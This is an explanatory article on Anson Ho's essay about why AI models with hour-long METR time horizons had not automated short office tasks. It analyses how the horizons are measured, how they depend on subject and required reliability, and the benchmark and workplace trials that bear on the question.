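# Anson Ho's "Where's my ten minute AGI?": why AI that can do short tasks has not automated jobs

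## The essay's question and the measurement behind it

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* is an essay by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence. It appeared on 2 May 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly commentary newsletter, which presents its writers' own opinions rather than the institute's. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that can do most of what a skilled human can do. Ho asks why AI models that could finish hour-long test tasks about half the time had not taken over even ten-minute pieces of ordinary work.

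The test results came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues proposed a single scale for a model's ability, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a stated chance of completing (50% unless the text names another rate). The best model in their study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and most of Ho's argument depends on what that hour measures. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, an interval called the doubling time.

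### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers began with 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest take a software developer between one and thirty seconds; one is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from a minute to around thirty hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research-engineering problems of about eight hours each. In the middle of the range, a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats after working out the rules from examples. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result, and none requires knowledge of a particular employer or code base.

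METR then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, drawing on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts only. No successful timing existed for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

Each model attempted each task about eight times and could run Python code and shell commands. The researchers scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance, so half-finished work on a hard problem usually counted as a fail.

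This gives each model a scatter of success rates against human times, and through the scatter Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the success curve. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{odds of success} = \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $k$ is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 note on the statistics, METR (2026) wrote the same curve as $p = \sigma(k(\log h - \log t))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The odds of success are then $e^{k(\log h - \log t)} = (h/t)^k$. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time whatever the slope. Halving the length of a task doubles the odds if $k = 1$ and quadruples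 them if $k = 2$.

Take a model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $k$ = 1:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

These values are close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Kwa and colleagues put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes in the body of the paper (the abstract gives "around 50 minutes") and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Going from a 50% to an 80% success rate multiplies the odds of success by four, and the horizon falls by a factor of about four, as a slope of one predicts.

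The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a given task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public page of results with questions and answers, gives the example of GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a good share of its failures were on tasks it failed consistently, and running it again would not fix those.

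The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task, in METR's sense, also has to be a connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because they could be split among a thousand people.

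Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The fitted line showed the horizon doubling every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the models' horizons up or down together.

### The puzzle, and what a "ten minute AGI" would be

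Most emails take less than an hour to write, and the best model had a horizon of about an hour, yet billions of people still write their own emails. If models can really do hour-long tasks, Ho asks, "why don't we see more real-world task automation?" The table raises this question more strongly than the headline figure does. An hour-long horizon means only even odds of success on an hour-long task, so it isn't surprising that people still do such tasks themselves. But the same curve predicts success on six out of seven ten-minute tasks. If it held for office work in general, much of that work should have been close to being automated.

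Ho accepts that people may be slow to use the tools but doubts that this is the main explanation. He cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27% of respondents reported never intentionally using AI at work. Of those, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, 14% said they did not understand how to use them, and 12% said they did not trust them. Ho calls the survey evidence weak, and rightly, because the most common answer does not distinguish between tools that don't help and employers that never adopted them.

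The phrase "ten minute AGI" makes sense in terms of a scale that the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed two years earlier in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo wanted to treat AGI as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. The time limit applies only to the humans. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and answer trivia, a one-minute AGI would look up facts and do simple computer tasks, and a one-hour AGI would write short articles and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. Ngo also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025, eight months after Ho's essay, AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes.

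A ten-minute time horizon is a much weaker achievement than ten-minute AGI. A model with that horizon passes about half of the ten-minute tasks in METR's collection, which consists mostly of software work. To meet Ngo's standard, a system has to do most ten-minute cognitive tasks, in every subject, better than most experts would. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Ngo guessed in 2023 that one-hour AGI was a couple of years off, and two years later METR happened to publish a figure of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues distinguished the two. They extrapolated to Ngo's one-month mark, but a footnote specified that they were forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not one-month AGI. They added that an AI with such a horizon might well be capable in other fields too.

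Ngo's definition has a difficulty that bears on Ho's emails. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could take one second to answer string theory questions far beyond any AI, by drawing on intuitions built up over many years. Ngo replied that it isn't a fair comparison to test an AI on the questions an expert has been studying. That seems reasonable as a rule for comparing AI with people, but much office work also relies on knowledge built up over time. A reply to a colleague that takes ten minutes to type draws on months of shared history, and any person or AI that takes over writing it needs that history too.

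### Ho's three reasons and what follows from them

Ho gives three reasons for the gap. First, time horizons depend heavily on the subject, and METR measured them almost entirely on software. Second, much real work needs a success rate far higher than 50%, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Third, real tasks come bundled with other tasks and with context (past conversations, preferences and knowledge of the organisation) that workers have and models lack.

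Ho thinks the dependence on subject is probably the most important reason, though he admits that it is hard to say how much each one contributes. He holds that the reasons are strong enough to explain why people still do many one-hour and even ten-minute tasks. A change of subject or a stricter pass mark gives the model a different horizon, usually a shorter one, and one can still ask how fast it grows, but bundling raises a doubt about whether task length is the right thing to measure at all.

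Splitting a long task into short ones creates new work, because the pieces depend on one another for context and it is hard to tell which piece caused a bad result. Ho illustrates the problem with an argument he regards as absurd: if AI could do every one-second task, it could do all the work in the economy, since any longer task splits into one-second pieces. Ngo was more hopeful about splitting, at least for the longest projects, and wrote that those lasting more than a year almost always break down into parts that can be done without knowledge of the whole project.

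Ho draws the fairly modest conclusion that METR's result does not mean AI can do most of the tasks humans can do in an hour. He doubted that METR's researchers believed it did, but he had seen people on Twitter read the paper that way. He accepts that METR found exponential improvement on the kind of task that software benchmarks usually capture, and he puts more weight on the seven-month doubling time than on the level any model had reached. He does not argue that automation will never come. He lists obstacles to fully automating email, some of them easy to remove and others, such as privacy and social norms about recording conversations, much harder.

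A calculation by Kwa and colleagues supports the preference for the doubling time over the level. If every horizon were really half as long as measured, AI would reach a one-month horizon only 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. By the same reckoning, horizons a tenth as long as measured would delay it by a little under two years. So if the dependence on subject and the need for reliability only shorten horizons by some fixed factor, they explain why the emails had still not been automated in 2025 but don't give much reason to expect a long wait. They would matter far more if horizons in other subjects, or at higher reliability, also grew more slowly.

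Ho and METR hardly disagree on the main point. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first-named author, commented under a repost of the essay that Ho's point about subjects was broadly right, and he had already begun comparing horizons across subjects. Even so, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, April 2026) reported that enthusiasts were still using METR's chart to claim that AGI was close, and noted that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

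Automating a job is harder than automating a task. AI automates a task if it produces a usable result with no human work on it, but to automate a job it has to do everything the job requires, including whatever people move on to once machines have taken some of the tasks. METR now says publicly that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or an outside contractor would need than to the time an experienced employee would. Its tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no measure of success that a program can compute. AI had already passed eight hours by March 2026, when METR had estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

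That answer covers subject and context but not reliability, which Kwa addressed in a January 2026 note on the metric's limits, published by METR (2026). Kwa wrote that a horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, because work that is hard to check, or where mistakes have serious consequences, may need a success rate of 98% or more. Kwa also warned against assuming that doubling the horizon doubles automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

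## Benchmark evidence: how results change with subject and required reliability

### How much the subject matters

Chess is Ho's most extreme example of how horizons vary by subject. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu ran a similar analysis on chess programs and found that those of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, while modern programs would have horizons of decades. The exact figures mean little, because Besiroglu had to guess how chess ratings translate into human thinking time, and nobody has data on how well people play with decades to think. But anyone who had used chess to forecast office automation in 1992 would have been badly wrong. Ho notes that some researchers once saw chess as highly relevant to building AGI, and he wonders whether the field is repeating the mistake with self-contained software problems.

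OSWorld, which is closer to office work, tests whether a model can carry out simple tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. People completed about 73% of the tasks, at a median of 112 seconds each. The top model when Ho wrote, UI-TARS-1.5, scored only 42.5%. Yet METR estimated at the time that the best model had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take people an hour. On some other tasks, models were far ahead of people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on a test of retrieving details from very long conversations, and Ho points out that most people would need days to read texts of that length.

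In a footnote, Ho forecast that scores on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, would pass 85% by the end of 2025, well above the human score. If the tasks were all about the same length and the slope were one, that would mean a horizon nearly eight times as long, or about three doublings in eight months, which is faster than METR's overall trend. Ho's point about subjects explains why people were still doing computer tasks in 2025, but he didn't predict that this would last long.

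METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the widest comparison across subjects. METR fitted the same kind of success curve to nine existing benchmarks, each with published AI scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new trials.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of task length. Each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. In the formula for the success curve, this slope corresponds to $k = 0.6/\ln 2 \approx 0.87$. The researchers then searched for the horizon that reproduced the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

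Science questions, maths contests and programming tests all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were therefore fairly typical of intellectual problems with a definite answer. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or somewhere between half a minute and five minutes. They were growing at about the same pace but were roughly two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system, which METR assessed by a different method, was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

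Nobody knows exactly why computer use lagged so far behind. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures in the examples they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that better tools might close much of the gap. But horizons were also short on WebArena, a test of web tasks that gives the model the page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The OSWorld estimate is also one of METR's less reliable ones, because it depends on overall scores and an assumed slope. Kwa repeated the figure of 40 to 100 in a January 2026 note for METR and added a physical example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

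In some subjects a time horizon may not mean anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that, at this rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Video length is a poor proxy for human working time, since people can skip through a video to find what they need. The price of a job should be a better proxy, but on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. If the difficulty of emails also depended on something other than the time they take to write, a time horizon for emails would not be useful.

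### A fixed gap or slower growth

How long a subject delays automation depends on whether AI's performance in it trails software by a fixed factor or also improves more slowly. Kwa discussed this with another commenter, Vasco Grilo, under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ho's essay. Grilo expected slower improvement on benchmarks whose scores are more nearly proportional to economic output. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates", and asked Grilo which ones he should check. Grilo had none in mind, but suggested those planned by Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated work tasks for AI.

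The two predictions lead to very different waits. If AI's time horizon in a subject is 100 times shorter than in software, it has to double $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ times to reach software's current level. That takes about 27 months with a doubling time of four months, but about 11 years with the 20-month doubling time that METR found for self-driving, and software would have moved much further ahead by then.

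In METR's nine-benchmark study, AI performance on computer use was far behind but growing at a similar rate, as Kwa predicted. The self-driving results fit Grilo's prediction, and they were the only series in the comparison that came from a product in use on the road. One car maker's system is weak evidence about office work, but METR acknowledged that it did not know whether AI performance on real tasks differs from performance on benchmarks by a constant factor or in its rate of improvement.

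Benchmarks may overstate the growth rate. People tend to build them in subjects where they expect progress soon. Benchmark tasks also cost little to run and score automatically, which makes them easy to use for reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task repeatedly and an automatic score rewards its successes. Kwa argued similarly in his January note for METR that because companies can train on anything a program can grade, it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate performance on real work. METR's comparison also left out most of what managers and nurses do, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

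METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that large differences between subjects persist even within AI research, though one round of testing can't show how fast the weaker skills are improving. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's internal figures to argue that horizons on real work are much shorter and growing more slowly, which would support Grilo's position.

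### What higher reliability does to the horizon

Ho's second reason follows from the success curve. Solving the formula for task length gives the longest task that a model can do at a required success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/k}$$

Ho starts from METR's task lengths of 60 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of one, meaning that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the task length falls to 60 minutes divided by 99, or about 36 seconds. Ho thinks real tasks often need 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, though he concedes that he doesn't know the right figure in general and that this weakens the argument. Even at 95%, the task length is only about three minutes, which was enough to explain why people still did ten-minute software tasks in 2025.

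It is much less convincing now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table repeats Ho's calculation for that horizon, once with his slope and once with the average slope from METR's original tasks.

| Required success rate | Odds needed | 60-minute horizon, $k$ = 1 | 27-hour horizon, $k$ = 1 | 27-hour horizon, $k$ = 0.87 |
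|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 60 minutes | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes | 6¾ hours | 5½ hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 3 minutes | 85 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 73 seconds | 33 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |

On these figures, the best models should fail a ten-minute software task about once in 160 attempts with the steeper slope, or once in 85 with the shallower one. In 2025 the same calculation gave one failure in seven. If the curve is right, unreliability no longer explains why a person would do a self-contained, checkable ten-minute software task, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

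Reliability still matters a great deal in subjects where AI is weaker, because the effects of subject and required reliability multiply. If the time horizon for some kind of office work is 100 times shorter than for software, the 16-minute software horizon at 99% reliability becomes about ten seconds. In 2025, the same calculation would have given about a third of a second.

### How far to trust the 99% figures

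METR does not publish 99% horizons and doesn't think present tests can measure them. In his January note for METR, Kwa estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's whole collection was smaller than that, even after METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 that month. The measurement would also require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were broken or unfair, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

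Small changes in the published figures also make a large difference to the estimated 99% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, gives METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Ho's calculation, as about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%. These are close to the 60 and 15 minutes that Ho used, but they imply a slope of about 1.4, which raises the 99% horizon from 36 seconds to nearly two minutes.

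Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of twelve hours. The model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, which implies a slope below 0.6. With such a slope, even a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute, no better than Ho's figure for 2025. It would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at a ten-minute task.

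The curve-fitting probably causes part of that shallow slope. In its March 2026 note on the statistics, METR explained that the logistic curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. A few failures there flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Reasonable alternative curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its slope would return to about one. So the table's figures of 8 and 16 minutes are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and the true figure could be much lower.

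Using an exponential curve instead gives answers close to Ho's. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a long task may work like a series of steps, each with its own chance of failure, so that the chance of success falls exponentially with length. If so, the 99% horizon is about 1.5% of the 50% horizon, or 52 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and 23 minutes for one with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of a collection of mathematical problems, found that exponential and logistic curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size.

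On its public results page, METR says it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, requiring 99% reliability would delay automation but not prevent it. Making up a 99-fold reduction in the horizon takes about 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

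Another objection is that people fail too. The professionals METR timed succeeded on nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. Ho replies that many of these failures had causes that don't apply to AI models. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up out of boredom or after an interruption. The pay scheme encouraged this, because people could earn more by guessing quickly or dropping a hard task for the next one.

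This is a good reason not to treat 50% as the normal human success rate on an hour's work. But it doesn't show that people reach 99% on ten-minute tasks. In Ho's own OSWorld example, people failed more than a quarter of tasks that typically took under two minutes. Human failures also affect METR's time scale, because METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

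*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) is the most detailed reanalysis of METR's results. It uses data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes Ho's ten minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

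Ten minutes lies in the middle of that flat stretch. A model that often fails half-hour tasks will therefore fail ten-minute ones more often than the logistic curve predicts, which explains a small part of Ho's puzzle. The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the curves almost coincide, so the correction does little to explain why people would still do ten-minute software tasks in late 2026.

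Nguyen and Fithian also found that other models' failures cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did. When a model attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. This weakens the argument from reliability, because someone who has learned which tasks a model always gets right can hand those over even if its average success rate is well below 99%. The average matters more when the work is unfamiliar, or when nobody can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail.

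## Trials on actual work: what happens when a task needs context

Ho's third reason is that workers start a task knowing things the model doesn't. Current models can write a plausible reply to an email faster than any person, but they lack context that the person who would normally answer it has. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho went through four kinds of email he had received over the previous year and listed the obstacles to automating each one.

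| Email | What the AI lacks | What it would take to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| About a possible job, with a chat to arrange | Whether Ho is interested, and when he is free | Access to his calendar, and a record of the opportunities he wants |
| Follow-up to a conversation about a project | What the two people said | Regular recording of conversations in person |
| Request for feedback on someone's work | Expertise in the subject | A more capable model, more than extra information |
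| Request for advice on entering Epoch AI's line of work | How Epoch AI works on the inside, and what such research is like for a person | Internal documents for the first; the second is mostly in people's heads |

Ho discusses calendars, recordings and preferences; the other remedies follow from the gaps he describes. Calendar access is easy to grant, but recordings would have to be kept secure, and everyone else in the room would have to agree to be recorded. Missing context isn't the whole problem even in Ho's own examples. The feedback email fits better under his first reason, since a model that doesn't understand the subject wouldn't be helped much by knowing Ho better.

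### Why splitting up the work doesn't help

If long tasks need too much background, one might try splitting them into pieces too small to need any. Ho takes this idea to its limit with the absurd example of automating an economy one second at a time.

An email that takes ten minutes to write can be split into 600 one-second pieces. To do the 400th, a worker has to know what the reply says so far, what the other person asked and what the sender wants from the exchange. Without that context the worker would be guessing, but reading it takes much longer than a second, so the piece is no longer a one-second task.

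Splitting a task also makes mistakes hard to trace, a problem machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. If the finished email offends its recipient, each sentence may still follow sensibly from the one before, and the fault may lie in an early choice of tone or in a fact that nobody passed on. A manager who sees only the bad outcome has 600 steps to check, and a training process that learns only from the outcome has the same problem.

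The splitting argument does work when the pieces are independent, as with a thousand separate maths problems, which METR counts as one short task repeated. Ho left open how much real work is like that. He also asked how much tasks depend on context as they get longer, and how hard it is to give AI the data it lacks.

### Tasks that arrive with their context

One way to approach those questions is to give a model realistic work along with the background it needs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, did this with 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task typically had a written request, some reference files and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same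 occupation compared the models' products with the human one without being told which was which.

The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Ho noted in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts within months, but that the economic effects remained muted.

Checking the work explains some of that. On the 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts and won 39% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that the work goes only 1.12 times faster if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand whenever the model's version is worse. By the same formula, a model that won half the time would make the work about 1.3 times faster, and one that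 always won about 3.6 times. The calculation slightly understates the saving, because human work often needs a review too. Even so, a model that matches experts is still far from automating a task, which would mean that nobody has to work on the result at all.

GDPval also includes the most direct test of Ho's third reason. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It still had the files, though, so it could have found much of what it needed there. Ho's emails are a harder case because some of the context comes from conversations that were never recorded.

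The broadest trial of this kind, MIT's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covered 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. GPT-5 wrote short scenarios for each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave more than 60,000 ratings, without knowing that the answers came from AI. They judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. About half matched the quality of an average worker, and 27% exceeded it.

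Success hardly depended on how long the task takes a person. Across all models, the fitted success curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} t$$

where $p$ is the chance of a usable answer and $t$ is the human time in minutes. The unit matters, and the paper's own averages confirm it. The median task takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, for which the curve gives 60%, the observed average. If $t$ were in hours, it would give 71%.

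The time horizon is about 100 hours when $p$ is 50% and less than three seconds when $p$ is 80%. Nine in ten tasks in the survey take 25 hours or less, so the first figure is near the top of the data, and the second is far below anything in it. In the formula for METR's success curve, this slope is $k = 0.27/\ln 10 \approx 0.12$, compared with about one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so going from 50% to 80% reliability divides the horizon by more than 100,000 instead of about four.

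With a curve this flat, small changes in the data also move the horizon a great deal. Early in the survey, raters saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and later in a random one. Mertens and colleagues fitted the two groups separately, and their coefficients give the following horizons:

| Ratings | Success on a 2.75-hour task | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 100 hours | 2.6 seconds |
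| Fixed order | 59% | 30 hours | 16 seconds |
| Random order | 61% | 165 hours | 1.2 seconds |

The two groups agree almost exactly on how often the models succeed at a typical task, yet one horizon is more than five times the other. For this kind of work, only the success rate is informative. Doubling times aren't informative either. The best models' horizon in the survey doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds much faster than METR's original seven, but their odds of success rose by only about 50% a year. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's data, they found a curve four times as steep. On that curve, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months. They prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

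Mertens and colleagues offer one possible account of why the curve is so flat, which connects with the splitting argument. Suppose a task of length $t$ needs $N = N_0 t^{\gamma}$ steps that depend on one another, and a model fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the last one. The slope then depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the task. A flat slope would mean that long tasks in this survey don't have many more dependent steps than short ones. It could also mean that failures are more random. Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in the reported times could explain the flat slope, and found that the typical error would have to be more than fivefold.

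The study's design may also contribute. GPT-5 screened out scenarios that lacked information needed to solve them. One four-hour task is to prepare a project status presentation for a customer. The prompt supplies the schedule and budget figures, the risks, the customer's main concern and the fact that two internal systems disagree about how much of the work is complete. An employee would have to find all that out, which could well take up much of the four hours. The raters saw only what the models saw, so they couldn't mark down an answer for ignoring context outside the prompt, such as what was said in a meeting last week.

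GDPval and the MIT survey both start from O\*NET, which omits some of the tasks people do at work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. High scores on listed tasks don't show whether AI can do the unlisted ones.

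Still, missing context can't be the only obstacle, because models also do badly on freelance work, which people usually do without a long shared history with the client. The Remote Labor Index, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on paid projects from freelance platforms. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still under 5% by mid-2026. Those results predate the current models.

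### Tasks that stay inside the job

Other trials keep the task in its original setting and judge the result by whether the people responsible for the task would accept it. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared this standard with automatic grading on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, close to the 43% that the success curve predicts for a model with a 59-minute horizon.

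METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found that none was good enough to merge into the project without changes. Even the four that passed every test included too few tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix those four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The model had done a good share of the work on those four attempts, but it had not automated any of the tasks.

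Fifteen attempts are too few to establish that the true rate of mergeable work was zero. A model whose work was fit to merge 18% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 15. The four attempts that passed the tests are even weaker evidence on their own. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, graded the work, and they called their repair times rough and subjective. Both projects also have unusually strict standards.

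The result is also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and METR ran it with basic tools. The researchers thought specialised tools and more computing time might give substantially better results, and that instructions written for each project might also help.

METR's study supports Ho's third reason less than it first appears to. The researchers chose projects whose discussions all take place in public, and they judged that no task needed private knowledge. The model had the context it needed, since it could have learned the project's conventions from the surrounding code, but its work didn't meet the standards those conventions implied.

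Ho ran his own trial in February 2026. He picked three tasks from Epoch AI's work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and forecast when AI would produce something he would use.

| Task | Result | Ho's forecast of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | Claude Code made a working site, but its predictions were badly off and features were missing | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
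| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft had so many small faults that Ho would rather start again | 5% by the end of 2026, 50% by around late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

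The third task takes a person about two hours and is mostly copying, pasting and formatting. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole text at once. At one point ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers, and Ho was ready to step in. Few people would give an agent with a 90% success rate unsupervised access to that button.

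Missing context was a main problem in only one of the three trials. For the website, Claude had the paper describing the model, the original page and a list of the graphs to build, but it still got the economics wrong. The publishing task failed on basic computer use, where AI's time horizons were already far shorter than in software. Only the article depended much on Ho's preferences. He thought Claude was held back less by its writing than by its data analysis, its graphs and its limited knowledge of what he likes. But he doubted it would be very hard to give an AI context about his preferences and Epoch AI's outlook. That is more optimistic than his 2025 essay, although written preferences are much easier to supply than unrecorded conversations.

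The trial provides dated predictions about specific pieces of work, which readers can test against later models. It can't give a failure rate for office work, because it covered only three tasks and one person did all the choosing, prompting and judging. Ho also deliberately chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI, and he thought other users might get better results.

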